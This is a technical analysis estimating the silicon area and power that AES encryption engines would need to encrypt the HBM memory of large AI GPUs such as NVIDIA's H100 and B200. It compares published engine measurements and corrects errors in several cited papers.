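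Some studies of AI accelerators nevertheless recommend smaller engines. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, repeat the figures from *SecureLoop*, note that the pipelined engine is 26 times the size of the serial one, and prefer the parallel design. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) makes the same choice. The choice is reasonable for the edge accelerator that Xuan and colleagues study. It is modelled on a phone chip, reads memory at 10 GB/s and runs at 2.75 GHz, so it needs only 3.6 bytes of keystream per cycle. Three parallel engines can supply that with 27,600 gates, while a pipelined engine would take 78,800 and be idle most of the time. A GPU that needs hundreds of engines would keep pipelined ones busy.

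*GuardNN* (2020) shows that small AES engines can add little area and power to a chip with low memory bandwidth. It estimates the overhead of encrypting the memory of Google's first TPU, a 28 nm AI accelerator, using an engine from an earlier study that occupies 0.0031 mm², draws 3.85 mW and encrypts 0.991 Gb/s. Matching the TPU's memory bandwidth would take 344 of these engines, which would add 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power. Together they would encrypt only 43 GB/s, about as much as one pipelined engine at 2.7 GHz. An 8 TB/s GPU would need almost 65,000 of the small engines.

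### Engines in newer processes

Most of the engines with both area and power figures are old. GPU makers now use 4 nm class or newer processes, and there is less public evidence for processes closer to these.

Galois' *21st Century Cryptography* (2022) provides a good measurement of AES power at 12 nm. It describes G1, a test chip funded by the US defence agency DARPA. GlobalFoundries manufactured the chip with several AES-256 blocks, some of which work without a central clock. Galois reports 20 Gb/s at 22 mW and 0.8 volts, or 1.1 pJ per bit. With a protection that varies the supply voltage at random, the chip encrypts 12 Gb/s at 14 mW, or 1.2 pJ per bit, so the protection reduces speed but adds hardly any energy per bit. Galois planned to integrate the voltage regulators in a later version, which suggests that these figures leave out the regulators' losses. Galois gives no area for the engines.

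AES-256 has 14 rounds, so energy per round is a fairer basis for comparing G1 with Intel's 45 nm chip. The 45 nm chip uses 0.24 pJ per bit in each round, and G1 uses 0.08 pJ, a third as much. The lower voltage accounts for a factor of 1.9, and the smaller circuits and different design account for the remaining factor of 1.6. Voltages have fallen much more slowly than circuit sizes in recent process generations, so designers can't count on a similar reduction with each new generation.

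Intel has published several engines made in Intel 4, the process it formerly called 7 nm. The fastest, described in *A 100-Gbps Fault-Injection Attack-Resistant AES-256 Engine* (2023), encrypts 100 Gb/s and detects attempts to extract the key by disturbing the circuit with a laser or a voltage drop. The added checks did not slow it down. For comparison, the researchers also attacked an unprotected engine that was fully unrolled, with separate hardware for each of the 14 rounds. If the protected engine also finishes a block every cycle, its clock runs at about 0.8 GHz.

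Two slower engines in the same process also resist physical attacks. *A 7-Gbps SCA-Resistant Multiplicative-Masked AES Engine in Intel 4 CMOS* describes a masked design, which uses random numbers to hide intermediate values. *A 4.7-to-5.3Gbps Fault-Injection Attack Resistant AES-256 Engine* reports that protection added 12% to the engine's area. The abstracts for all three Intel 4 engines give speeds but not power or area in square millimetres, so they don't show how much of either a pipelined engine would need on a current GPU.

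Chip designers can also buy engines that are fast enough. Synopsys, a supplier of chip design software and ready-made circuit blocks, sells AES-XTS cores for HBM and other memory. Neustadter (2022), in *Memory Security and Ultra High-Performance AES-XTS Encryption/Decryption*, gives their throughput as 128 to 4,096 bits per cycle. The largest core therefore has the throughput of 32 pipelined engines. At 1 GHz it would encrypt 512 GB/s, just enough for one of the 16 memory controllers on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra. Synopsys lists area among the properties that customers can optimise, but Neustadter does not give figures for area or power.

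A recent projection is much more optimistic than the measurements from chips. *Tessera* (2026), a design for encrypting AI models in the memory of small devices, assumes that a pipelined AES-256 engine has 100,000 gates of 0.4 µm² each at 28 nm, or 0.04 mm² in total. The engine would run at 1.4 GHz, encrypt 179 Gb/s and use 0.5 pJ per bit, or 90 mW.

The gate count is plausible, since adding four rounds to the 78,800-gate engine in *SecureLoop* would give about 110,000 gates if that engine is for AES-128. The density of 4,480 Gb/s per mm² is harder to believe, because it is six times what Intel measured for AES-256 at 45 nm, and perfect shrinking from 45 to 28 nm would explain only a factor of 2.6. Multiplying gate count by gate size omits the gaps that wiring requires. A gate count is also a poor guide to area unless the clock speed is known, because fast circuits need larger gates; Lee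 and colleagues assumed a clock of only 100 MHz for their accelerator. The energy figure looks low, since G1 used twice as much energy per bit in a newer process.

The next table compares the engines on the same scale. The entries for Yitbarek and colleagues' engine use the estimates from the Atom, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

| Engine | Process | Basis | Throughput | Area | Power | Gb/s per mm² | pJ per bit |
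|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yitbarek and colleagues, AES-128, pipelined | 45 nm | Synthesis | 307 Gb/s | about 0.26 mm² | up to 0.43 W | about 1,200 | 1.4–2.8 |
| Mathew and colleagues, AES-128, 1.1 V | 45 nm | Silicon | 53 Gb/s | 0.052 mm² | 125 mW | 1,020 | 2.4 |
| The same chip, AES-256, 1.1 V | 45 nm | Silicon | 38 Gb/s | 0.052 mm² | 125 mW | 730 | 3.3 |
| The same chip, AES-128, 0.32 V | 45 nm | Silicon | 0.8 Gb/s | 0.052 mm² | 0.41 mW | 15 | 0.51 |
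| Small engine in *GuardNN* | 28 nm | Earlier study | 0.991 Gb/s | 0.0031 mm² | 3.85 mW | 320 | 3.9 |
| *Tessera*, AES-256, pipelined | 28 nm | Projection | 179 Gb/s | 0.04 mm² | 90 mW | 4,480 | 0.5 |
| Kumar and colleagues, AES-128 | 14 nm | Silicon | 0.839 Gb/s | 0.0049 mm² | – | 171 | – |
| Galois G1, AES-256 | 12 nm | Silicon | 20 Gb/s | – | 22 mW | – | 1.1 |
| Intel's 100 Gb/s engine, AES-256 | Intel 4 | Silicon | 100 Gb/s | – | – | – | – |

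Among engines running at their normal voltage, density varies by a factor of 26, and the lowest density is on the newest process with an area figure, so engine design matters more here than the process. For a GPU, the two fast 45 nm engines are the best starting point for area, although using them means scaling across many process generations. G1 is the better guide to energy because its process is much closer to those of current GPUs.

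### Servers that encrypt all their memory

When Yitbarek and colleagues wrote their paper, AMD had announced full memory encryption for its upcoming processors but had not said how much it would slow them down. AMD has included it in its EPYC server CPUs since 2017, and Intel added it to its mainstream Xeon server CPUs in 2021 as Total Memory Encryption. In both, the encryption engines have to keep up with the memory channels, as they would on a GPU.

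According to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, AMD's flagship EPYC for 2026 has 256 cores and 16 memory channels. AMD claims up to 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth per socket with the fastest memory modules, which make 12.8 billion transfers per second. Each transfer carries 8 bytes, so each channel delivers 102.4 GB/s and all 16 deliver 1.64 TB/s.

By the sizing rule, Venice would need 52 pipelined engines running at 2 GHz to encrypt memory at that rate. If the channels can't share engines, each channel needs four, for a total of 64. An 8 TB/s GPU from 2024 or 2025 needs 250 at the same clock, about five times the 52 for Venice. The gap between that GPU and the three-channel Xeon in the 2017 study is much larger.

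Venice may also have AES engines made in a fairly recent process. AMD lists both 2 nm and 6 nm manufacturing for the chip. Earlier EPYC generations have their memory controllers on a separate die made in an older process than the cores. If Venice does the same, its AES engines are on the 6 nm die and would be smaller on a 4 nm GPU.

Neither AMD nor Intel appears to have published the area or power of these engines. *The feasibility of memory encryption and authentication*, a thesis on the hardware AES-GCM requires, found that earlier research had simulated how memory encryption affects performance but largely ignored silicon area and power. CPU makers do consider both acceptable at 1.6 TB/s, since they ship the engines in products they sell partly on performance per watt, but we can't infer from this whether the engines take up 0.1% or 2% of the silicon.

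## The die area the engines would occupy

Two published arguments about the size of AES engines on a GPU lead to opposite conclusions. Extended to 8 TB/s, one gives an area of more than 1,000 mm² and the other about 2 mm². NVIDIA's B200 has two dies of roughly 800 mm² each, so the engines would fill well over half of the GPU by the first estimate and about 0.1% of it by the second. Both arguments misuse Intel's measurements of engines it built.

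### The argument for more than 1,000 mm²

Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, argue that a GPU can't afford enough engines to encrypt everything in its memory. (Their own design, SEAL, encrypts only part of a neural network.) The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state-of-the-art pipelined AES engine delivers about 8 GB/s.
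2. A memory controller generally has one engine, so a GPU with six controllers can encrypt 48 GB/s, while its graphics memory delivers more than 160 GB/s.
3. One engine usually takes up more than 1 mm² and draws hundreds or thousands of milliwatts.
4. A GPU or CPU die measures 90 to 600 mm², and less than 10% of that is left for memory controllers.
5. It is therefore "ruinously costly" to put more engines into the controllers.

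The conclusion follows if the premises are right. At 8 TB/s, the premises imply 1,000 AES engines with a total area of more than 1,000 mm², but the memory controllers on the dies would occupy at most 160 mm² in total.

The fourth premise is loosely supported, since the references are a news article about a photograph of the GTX 1080's die and a Reddit thread on die sizes, but it is plausible. The second describes a habit of earlier CPU designs, and a GPU designer could depart from it if engines were small. So nearly everything depends on the third premise, which Zuo and colleagues support with this table:

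| Engine | Area | Power | Latency | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morioka and Satoh | – | 1,920 mW | 10 cycles | 1.5 GB/s |
| Mathew and colleagues | 1.1 mm² | 125 mW | 20 cycles | 6.6 GB/s |
| Ensilica | 1.4 mm² | – | 11 cycles | 8 GB/s |
| Sayilar and Chiou | 6.3 mm² | 6,207 mW | 20 cycles | 16 GB/s |
| Liu and Baas | 6.6 mm² | 1,580 mW | 152 cycles | 19 GB/s |

### A voltage in the area column

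The 1.1 mm² figure for Intel's 45 nm engine is almost certainly a mistake. Mathew and colleagues report a layout area of 0.052 mm², which is 21 times smaller.

The 1.1 mm² in this row of the table is probably the supply voltage, copied into the wrong column. For this row, Zuo and colleagues cite the project's earlier conference paper, *53Gbps native GF(24)2 composite-field AES-encrypt/decrypt accelerator* (Mathew, Sheikh and colleagues, 2010). Its abstract gives no total area, but ends with 125 mW "measured at 1.1V, 50°C", and the table lists 1.1 and 125 in the adjacent area and power columns. The 1.1 mm² might instead be the area of a larger test chip that contained the engine, but that still wouldn't be the area of the engine itself.

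The area of the engine's S-boxes confirms the smaller figure. All 32 take up 0.024 mm², nearly half of 0.052 mm², which is a normal share for the largest part of an AES circuit. They would take up only 2% of a 1.1 mm² engine. The other 98% would have to hold the row shifts, which are just wires, and the column mixing, key XORs, registers and control, none of which needs close to 1 mm² at 45 nm.

The throughput is correct. The chip reached 53 Gb/s (6.6 GB/s), and 66 Gb/s (8.2 GB/s) at a higher voltage of 1.35 V. The higher figure may be the source of the 8 GB/s in the first premise. But the premise describes a pipelined engine, and this one is iterative.

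Two of the other areas in the table are not for dedicated AES engines. Sayilar and Chiou's 6.3 mm² is for Cryptoraptor, a reconfigurable processor. *IMCRYPTO* (2021), which compares several encryption accelerators, lists it as a 45 nm design that supports most symmetric ciphers. Its 16 GB/s is equivalent to 20 Gb/s per mm², a fiftieth of the throughput per mm² of Intel's engine from the same process generation, because of its flexibility. Liu and Baas ran AES as software on an array of small programmable processors, which also explains the latency of 152 cycles. The remaining area, 1.4 mm², is for Ensilica's commercial core. It can't be scaled to a current GPU because the table doesn't give the core's manufacturing process.

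Zuo, Hua and colleagues repeated the error in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators*, the version they published at a design automation conference in 2021. It still lists 1.1 mm² and includes the same sentence about ruinous cost.

The correction matters for the experiment in both papers. Zuo and colleagues simulated a GeForce GTX 480, a 2010 graphics card with six memory controllers and 177 GB/s of memory bandwidth. With one 8 GB/s engine per controller, the card carried out 45% to 54% fewer instructions per cycle when multiplying matrices. Five copies of Intel's engine in each controller would have kept up with the memory. All 30 would occupy 1.6 mm² at 45 nm, compared with about 529 mm² for the GTX 480's 40 nm die. Removing the bottleneck would therefore have added 0.3% to the die area, not counting keys and buffers.

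### The argument for 2 mm²

Yuan and colleagues reached a much lower figure for the 64 pipelined engines in their simulated 868 GB/s GPU. They looked up the areas of three published engines and chose the newest, the 14 nm design by Kumar and colleagues, at 0.0049 mm². To convert this to the 12 nm process of NVIDIA's Quadro GV100, they multiplied it by the square of the ratio of the process names:

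0.0049 mm² × (12 / 14)² = 0.0036 mm²

Sixty-four such engines take up 0.23 mm², or 0.03% of the GV100's 815 mm² die. At the same 850 MHz clock, 8 TB/s requires 589 engines, which would occupy 2.1 mm².

The area and the throughput come from different engines. Kumar and colleagues describe theirs as a "16-b serial" accelerator, which processes two bytes at a time, and it encrypts 0.839 Gb/s. Yuan and colleagues assume 13.6 GB/s per engine, or 108.8 Gb/s, which is 130 times as much. At 0.839 Gb/s per engine, 8 TB/s would take about 76,000 engines and 275 mm² at 12 nm.

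The S-boxes provide a check here too. A pipelined AES-128 engine needs 160 of them, which would take up 0.121 mm² at 759 µm² each, the size of Intel's compact 45 nm S-box. Scaling that to 12 nm by Yuan and colleagues' own rule gives 0.0086 mm² for the S-boxes alone, more than twice the area they give for the whole engine.

Their list also gives an area of 13,241 µm² for an AES-128 engine at 130 nm, which looks wrong as well. Satoh, Morioka and colleagues at IBM needed 0.052 mm², about four times as much, for what they called an extremely small AES circuit of 5,400 gates, even on a slightly finer 110 nm process. (Intel's 45 nm engine has the same area by coincidence.) At IBM's gate size, adjusted for the process, 13,241 µm² would hold about 1,000 gates, fewer than an engine needs just to store its data and key. The figure may cover only part of the circuit.

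Yuan and colleagues' third area, 0.15 mm² for Intel's 45 nm engine, is nearly three times the published 0.052 mm², and they don't explain what it includes. The smaller figure is for the layout of two rounds, and Mathew and colleagues don't mention key expansion, the circuitry that derives the round keys from the main key, in their abstract. Key expansion and the input and output registers could account for much of the extra 0.1 mm², but neither source confirms this. 0.15 mm² is therefore a cautious estimate of the area of a complete engine.

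This entry would have been a better choice for Yuan and colleagues than the one they used. Their scaling rule gives it an area of 0.011 mm² and a throughput of 53 Gb/s. Their GPU would need about 131 of these engines, with a total area of 1.4 mm², which is six times their estimate but still only 0.17% of the die. Their error is larger than the one in SEAL's table but matters less, because their conclusion that the engines are small still holds.

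### Scaling the engine to a 4 nm class process

Intel's 45 nm engine is the best basis for a new estimate, since its area and speed come from the same working chip. At 53 Gb/s per copy, matching 8 TB/s (64,000 Gb/s) takes 1,208 copies, which occupy 63 mm². AES-256 lowers the throughput to 38 Gb/s per copy, so the total rises to 1,685 copies and 88 mm². These areas are for 45 nm, whereas the B200 uses a 4 nm class process from TSMC.

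Squaring the ratio of the process names, as Yuan and colleagues did, would shrink the engines by a factor of (45 / 4)² = 127. Between 14 and 12 nm the rule does little harm, because the factor is only 1.4. Over a longer distance it fails, since the names stopped corresponding to any dimension on the chip long ago. The densities of finished chips are a better guide:

| Chip | Process | Transistors | Die area | Millions of transistors per mm² | Density relative to the Xeon |
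|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon W3520 | Intel 45 nm | 0.731 billion | 263 mm² | 2.8 | 1 |
| NVIDIA GTX 480 | TSMC 40 nm | 3.0 billion | about 529 mm² | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| NVIDIA GV100 | TSMC 12 nm | 21.1 billion | 815 mm² | 26 | 9.3 |
| NVIDIA H100 | TSMC 4 nm class | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 | 35 |
| NVIDIA B200 | TSMC 4 nm class | 208 billion | at most 1,716 mm² | at least 121 | at least 44 |

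The B200's area in this table is an upper limit. NVIDIA says each of the two dies is as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, which is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm².

From the GV100 to the H100, the density rose by a factor of 3.8. The names, 12 and 4, would predict 9.

The right factor for the engine depends on how densely Intel laid it out. The Xeon has half the transistor density of the GTX 480. Their processes are only one small step apart, and the difference is mainly due to the larger, faster circuits that a CPU needs to run at 2.7 GHz. Mathew and colleagues designed their engine for CPUs of this kind, and each of its round circuits completes about 2.1 billion rounds per second, so the Xeon is the natural reference. Scaling from it gives a factor of 35 for the H100 or 44 for the B200. But the engine may already have been as dense as a GPU. In that case, the factor for the H100 is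 only about 22, based on the GTX 480 and adjusted for the step from 45 to 40 nm.

| Shrink factor | AES-128, 8 TB/s | AES-256, 8 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (GTX 480 to H100, adjusted) | 2.9 mm² | 4.0 mm² |
| 35 (Xeon to H100) | 1.8 mm² | 2.5 mm² |
| 44 (Xeon to B200) | 1.4 mm² | 2.0 mm² |
| 127 (process names) | 0.5 mm² | 0.7 mm² |

The last row is there only for comparison. The others put the AES-256 engines at 2 to 4 mm².

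Whole-chip densities give only a rough estimate of how much an AES engine would shrink, because they average over logic, cache and the analogue circuits that drive the memory wires. In recent processes logic has shrunk faster than cache, and analogue circuits have hardly shrunk at all. An AES engine is almost pure logic, so it may shrink by a larger factor than the table suggests. But AES also needs a lot of wiring for its size, because each round makes every byte affect four bytes of the result, and wires have shrunk less than transistors.

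Clock speed makes a larger difference. The estimate assumes that the round circuits run at about 2.1 GHz on the GPU, as they did in 2010. If the designer chose 1 GHz, the GPU would need 7,000 round circuits for AES-256 instead of 3,370. Each circuit takes up half of the 0.052 mm² layout, so together they would occupy 182 mm² at 45 nm, or 5.1 mm² after shrinking by a factor of 35. The increase would be smaller in practice because slower circuits can use smaller transistors.

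If every copy of the engine needed the unexplained 0.15 mm², the AES-256 total would be 253 mm² at 45 nm, which is an upper limit. This shrinks to 7 mm² with a factor of 35 and to 11.5 mm² with the pessimistic factor of 22. A GPU wouldn't need key expansion hardware in every copy, though, because many engines can share round keys, which change only when the main key does.

### Counting gates instead

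The second way to estimate the area avoids shrinking an old layout. It starts from the number of logic gates in an engine, which changes little from one process to the next. *Tessera* puts a pipelined AES-256 engine at about 100,000 gates. The unit is a NAND gate with two inputs, the usual yardstick for circuit size, which has four transistors. At 1 GHz, the engines for 8 TB/s therefore contain:

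500 engines × 100,000 gates × 4 transistors = 200 million transistors

That is a lot of logic by 2010 standards, more than a quarter of the transistors in the Xeon, but the B200 has 208 billion transistors. The next table repeats the calculation for other accelerators, using their bandwidth, their engine counts at 1 GHz and the manufacturers' published transistor counts.

| Accelerator | Engines | Transistors in the engines | Transistors in the GPU | Share |
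|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 210 | 84 million | 80 billion | 0.11% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 500 | 200 million | 208 billion | 0.10% |
| AMD MI355X | 500 | 200 million | 185 billion | 0.11% |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,200 | 480 million | 336 billion | 0.14% |
| AMD MI455X | 1,457 | 583 million | 320 billion | 0.18% |

The share of the die that the engines would occupy has begun to rise, because HBM4 increased bandwidth faster than new processes increased transistor counts. The MI455X has 2.9 times the memory bandwidth of the MI355X but only 1.7 times as many transistors. The share is still very small, but it would become noticeable if that continued for several generations.

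At the H100's density, 200 million transistors take up 2.0 mm². This falls within the range from the first method, but the agreement is partly luck, because two differences between the estimates nearly cancel. At the Xeon's density, the 88 mm² of 45 nm engines would contain about 240 million transistors, so each of Intel's round circuits has about two and a half times as many transistors as *Tessera*'s gate count implies. But Intel's circuit also runs at twice the speed assumed here, so the GPU needs half as many circuits. Intel's circuit is larger partly because it can decrypt as well as encrypt, which a counter-mode design doesn't need.

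The gate count is only a round number for a design that nobody has built. Satoh and colleagues' faster circuit gives a higher estimate. It has 21,300 gates, encrypts at 2.6 Gb/s, can also decrypt, and probably completes one round per cycle. Fourteen copies in a row would make a pipelined AES-256 engine with 298,000 gates, which overstates the size because each copy would include its own control logic. Even so, 500 such engines would have about 600 million transistors, or 0.3% of the B200's total, and would occupy 6 mm² at the H100's density.

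*Tessera* also reports that its 0.04 mm² engine would occupy less than 0.02% of the die of NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, which is about 300 mm², but that figure counts only one engine. One engine encrypts 22.4 GB/s, and the Orin's memory delivers up to 204.8 GB/s. Matching that bandwidth would take ten engines, which would occupy 0.13% of the die, about the same share as for the large GPUs.

For AES-256 at 8 TB/s, a reasonable range is 2 to 5 mm² in a 4 nm class process. The two published figures are not directly comparable with this range. Yuan and colleagues' 2.1 mm² is for AES-128 at 12 nm, and the Intel engine would need 6.7 mm² at 12 nm.

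### Room on the die

An engine area of 2 to 5 mm² would be 0.1% to 0.3% of the B200's roughly 1,600 mm² of silicon. Manufacturers routinely give up more die area than that to defects. The H100 has 144 streaming multiprocessors (processor cores), but NVIDIA switches off 12 of them in its main server version so that it can still use dies with a few faulty cores. Those 12 take up several per cent of the die.

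The engines would have to sit beside the memory controllers, where space is tighter. If Zuo and colleagues are right that controllers take up less than 10% of a die, the B200's controllers occupy at most about 160 mm², and the engines would add about 1% to 3% to that. If the controllers take up only 5% of the die, the engines would add up to 6%. Eight HBM stacks, each about 11 mm wide, face about 88 mm of die edge. Spread evenly along that edge, 5 mm² of engines would form a strip less than 0.06 mm deep. Moving everything else inwards by that distance would inconvenience the layout team but wouldn't force NVIDIA to leave out a memory channel.

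On AMD's accelerators, the area depends on which die holds the memory controllers. In the MI355X, the compute dies are made in a 3 nm class process, and the controllers are on two input/output dies made at 6 nm. TSMC's 6 nm process is a slightly denser version of its 7 nm process, in which NVIDIA's A100 fits 54.2 billion transistors into 826 mm². The A100 has 24 times the transistor density of the Xeon, so the AES-256 engines would occupy about 3.7 mm² at that density, compared with 2.5 mm² in the H100's process.

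The MI455X needs nearly three times as much encryption throughput, but it is made in a newer process. AMD makes its compute dies at 2 nm and its cache and communication dies at 3 nm, so engines beside the memory controllers would probably be made at 3 nm. AMD gives a total of 320 billion transistors but no die areas, so the comparison for this chip has to use transistor counts. The same applies to NVIDIA's Rubin, except that its two main dies are again close to the maximum printable size. If its 336 billion transistors were all on those two dies, 480 million of them would occupy about 2.5 mm².

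### The cache that would fit in the same space

GPU designers would more likely compare the engines with cache, which can fill almost any spare area on a die and nearly always improves performance a little. Yuan and colleagues calculated that 32 engines would displace 614 KB of their GPU's 6 MB level-2 cache. Together with the other security hardware in their design, the engines would displace about 1.5 MB, or a quarter of the cache.

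The engine area and the cache area in that conversion are both too small. The paper estimated cache areas at 32 nm with CACTI, a standard modelling program, then scaled them to 12 nm using the nanometre figures in the process names. This gave 0.018 mm² for 96 KB, or 0.023 µm² per bit, including everything around the memory cells. In TSMC's 16 nm process, from which the 12 nm one derives, a single cell takes up 0.07 µm², so the cache estimate is too small by a factor of at least three. The two errors partly cancel, which makes the 614 KB figure more accurate than either area.

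For a 4 nm class GPU, the memory cell of TSMC's 5 nm process is a fair reference, at 0.021 µm². An area of 2 to 5 mm² would hold 11 to 28 MB of bare cells. A working cache also needs address tags, amplifiers and wiring, so about half of that is realistic, or 6 to 14 MB. The B200 has 126 MB of level-2 cache, so the engines would occupy as much area as 5% to 11% of it. This percentage is much higher than the engines' 0.3% share of the die because cache packs a large share of a GPU's transistors into a small share of its area. Measured in transistors, the engines are equivalent to only about 4 MB of cache, since each bit takes six.

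The effect of losing that cache depends on the program. Yuan and colleagues simulated their GPU with level-2 caches from 4 to 6 MB. Performance hardly changed on many of their benchmarks, including those that stream large amounts of data and miss the cache most of the time. A few with moderate memory traffic slowed noticeably. Text generation, the workload whose weights the encryption protects, resembles the streaming programs because a large model's weights are hundreds of times the size of any of these caches. It would probably lose little speed if a designer gave up 14 MB of the B200's cache for encryption.

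## The power the engines would draw

Large GPUs lower their clock speed when they reach a power limit, so AES engines that take up very little of the die can still slow computation if they draw enough power.

The power depends on the energy per bit and the bandwidth. With e for the energy per bit in picojoules, R for the bandwidth in terabits per second (Tb/s) and P for the power in watts:

P = e × R

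The power the engines draw, in watts, is the energy they use per bit in picojoules multiplied by the bandwidth in terabits per second. The units need no conversion factor because a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules, a terabit is 10¹² bits, and a watt is one joule per second. A bandwidth of 8 TB/s is 64 Tb/s, so each picojoule per bit adds 64 W. If the energy per bit is the same, 250 engines at 2 GHz draw as much power as 500 engines at 1 GHz.

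The next table applies the rule to several engines already described and to one older-style design. *An ASIC Design Flow for High-Level Synthesis of Asynchronous Circuits* (Warunjikar and Desai, 2026) reports about 17 Gb/s and 240 mW for a pipelined AES-128 engine in a 130 nm process, extrapolated from a detailed simulation of two of its ten rounds.

| Engine | Process and voltage | pJ per bit | Power at 8 TB/s |
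|---|---|---|---|
| Warunjikar and Desai, AES-128 (simulated) | 130 nm, 1.8 V | about 14 | about 900 W |
| Mathew and colleagues, AES-256 | 45 nm, 1.1 V | 3.3 | 211 W |
| Mathew and colleagues, AES-128 | 45 nm, 1.1 V | 2.36 | 151 W |
| Galois G1, AES-256, with random voltage changes | 12 nm | 1.2 | 75 W |
| Galois G1, AES-256 | 12 nm, 0.8 V | 1.1 | 70 W |
| Mathew and colleagues, AES-128, low voltage | 45 nm, 0.32 V | 0.51 | 33 W |
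| Mathew and colleagues, AES-128, best efficiency | 45 nm | 0.45 | 29 W |

Encrypting 8 TB/s would take about as much power at 130 nm as a whole modern GPU uses, and 70 W at 12 nm. The two lowest figures come from the oldest fabricated chip in the table, which reached them by running at very low voltage.

### Trading area for power

Running the engines at a lower voltage saves power because switching energy grows with the square of the voltage. But the lower voltage also drives less current through each gate, which slows the engines, so the chip needs more of them for the same bandwidth.

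Reaching 8 TB/s with the engine that Mathew and colleagues measured would take 80,000 copies at 0.32 V, compared with 1,208 at 1.1 V. In a 4 nm class process, with the H100's density as a guide, the copies would occupy about 120 mm² at 0.32 V and about 2 mm² at 1.1 V. At 1.35 V the engine encrypts 66 Gb/s, a quarter more than at 1.1 V, but it would use about 50% more energy per bit if that energy scales with the square of the voltage.

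A GPU designer would probably choose a smaller voltage reduction. Lowering the supply from 0.75 to 0.6 V cuts the switching energy by 36%. If that halved the engines' speed, they would need twice the area, or 4 to 10 mm² for AES-256, which is well under 1% of the B200's silicon. But the engines would need their own power supply, whose regulator would waste some of the energy saved, and they would take longer to produce each block.

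### From 12 nm to a 4 nm class process

Current GPUs use newer processes than any engine with a published power figure, so the published figures have to be scaled. The best starting point is the 1.1 pJ per bit that Galois measured at 12 nm, because it needs the least scaling and covers all 14 rounds of AES-256.

G1 ran at 0.8 V, and TSMC's 2022 annual report lists 0.75 V for its 5 nm process. Energy per bit scales with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage saves 12% and leaves 0.97 pJ per bit, or 62 W at 8 TB/s. This is a cautious upper limit because it assumes that smaller transistors and shorter wires save no energy.

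A lower limit comes from the savings manufacturers advertise:

- TSMC gives a power saving of 55% for its 7 nm process over its 16 nm one, which is of the same generation as the process used for G1.
- According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Extends Its 5nm Family With A New Enhanced-Performance N4P Node*, the 5 nm process uses 30% less power than the 7 nm one at the same speed.
- Electronics360's *TSMC enhances 5 nm process technology* (2021) reports that N4P, a 4 nm class version, is 22% more power-efficient than the original 5 nm process.

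Together they give:

1.1 × 0.45 × 0.70 / 1.22 = 0.28 pJ per bit

At 8 TB/s, that is 18 W. Such percentages describe favourable test circuits, and an AES engine may not benefit as much.

Density figures from the same sources provide a check. TSMC advertises three times the logic density of 16 nm for its 7 nm process, and WikiChip Fuse gives a further factor of 1.8 for 5 nm. Together, these reduce a circuit's area by a factor of 5.4 and its lengths by a factor of about 2.3. Capacitance shrinks roughly in line with length, so with the lower voltage, the engines would use 0.42 pJ per bit, or 27 W at 8 TB/s.

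A reasonable range for AES-256 is therefore 0.3 to 1 pJ per bit, or 19 to 64 W at 8 TB/s, and the lower half is more likely. With 500 engines at 1 GHz, each would draw 38 to 128 mW. Zuo and colleagues assumed that each engine would draw hundreds or thousands of milliwatts when they argued that a GPU couldn't accommodate enough of them.

Using AES-128, which has fewer rounds, would reduce the power to 14 to 46 W. XTS with a separate tweak for every 64 bytes would draw a quarter more power than counter mode. Engines on the 6 nm controller dies of AMD's MI355X would not get the power savings of newer processes, and the most optimistic estimate for them is about 0.5 pJ per bit, or 32 W.

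### The estimate of 11% for an H100

A much higher estimate comes from Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose hardware that would let AI developers prove what they have used their chips for, and they consider encrypting the data that passes in and out of the chip. By their estimate, encrypting all the HBM traffic of an H100 would take about 11% of its power. The argument runs as follows:

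1. AES-256 applies 14 rounds of four operations each to the data, or roughly 50 operations per byte.
2. Authentication with GCM takes about half as long as the AES part, which raises the total to about 75 operations per byte.
3. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers.
4. Its HBM delivers about 3 TB/s, so encryption would use this share of the GPU's operations:

(3 × 10¹² × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 0.114

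The calculation gives a share of the H100's peak computing throughput. This equals a share of its power only if a step of AES uses as much energy as one of the GPU's own arithmetic operations. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) gives the H100's power limit as 700 W. Dividing that by peak throughput gives 0.35 pJ per operation. At 75 operations per byte, encryption would use 26.5 pJ per byte, or 3.3 pJ per bit, with about 2.2 pJ per bit for AES and the rest for authentication.

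This estimate is probably too low for AES running as software on the GPU. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second only in its matrix units, which multiply and add. They can't look up bytes in an S-box, so AES would have to run on the ordinary cores, which perform far fewer operations per second.

The energy per operation implied by Petrie and Aarne is too high for dedicated engines. In a dedicated engine, shifting the rows, one of the four operations in each round, takes only wires. XORing a byte with a key takes eight gates and no instruction to fetch or decode. The 700 W also powers the HBM, the caches and everything else on the module, most of which an AES engine doesn't use. G1 uses 8.8 pJ per byte, or about 0.16 pJ for each of the 56 operations in the first step of the argument. That is less than half of Petrie and Aarne's implied figure, although G1's process is several generations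 older than the H100's.

A fair comparison has to include authentication. Petrie and Aarne allow half the energy of AES for it, which raises the range for a 4 nm class process to 0.45–1.5 pJ per bit. At 3 TB/s, that is 11 to 36 W, or 1.5% to 5% of 700 W, so their 11% is two to seven times too high. They call it an order-of-magnitude estimate and add that dedicated hardware might do better, so the result doesn't contradict them. The overestimate matters more if someone applies their figure to a newer GPU. At 8 TB/s, 3.3 pJ per bit would be 212 W, enough to make designers hesitate to encrypt HBM at all.

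### Power limits and the memory's own consumption

The AES engines would draw 19 to 64 W on a B200. That is 2% to 6% of the 1,000 W power limit given in *The 1/W Law* (2026), a study of the energy efficiency of AI inference. Petrie and Aarne mention up to 1,200 W of heat. On an H100, the engines would take 1% to 4% of 700 W. The B300 has the same memory bandwidth as the B200, so its engines would draw the same power.

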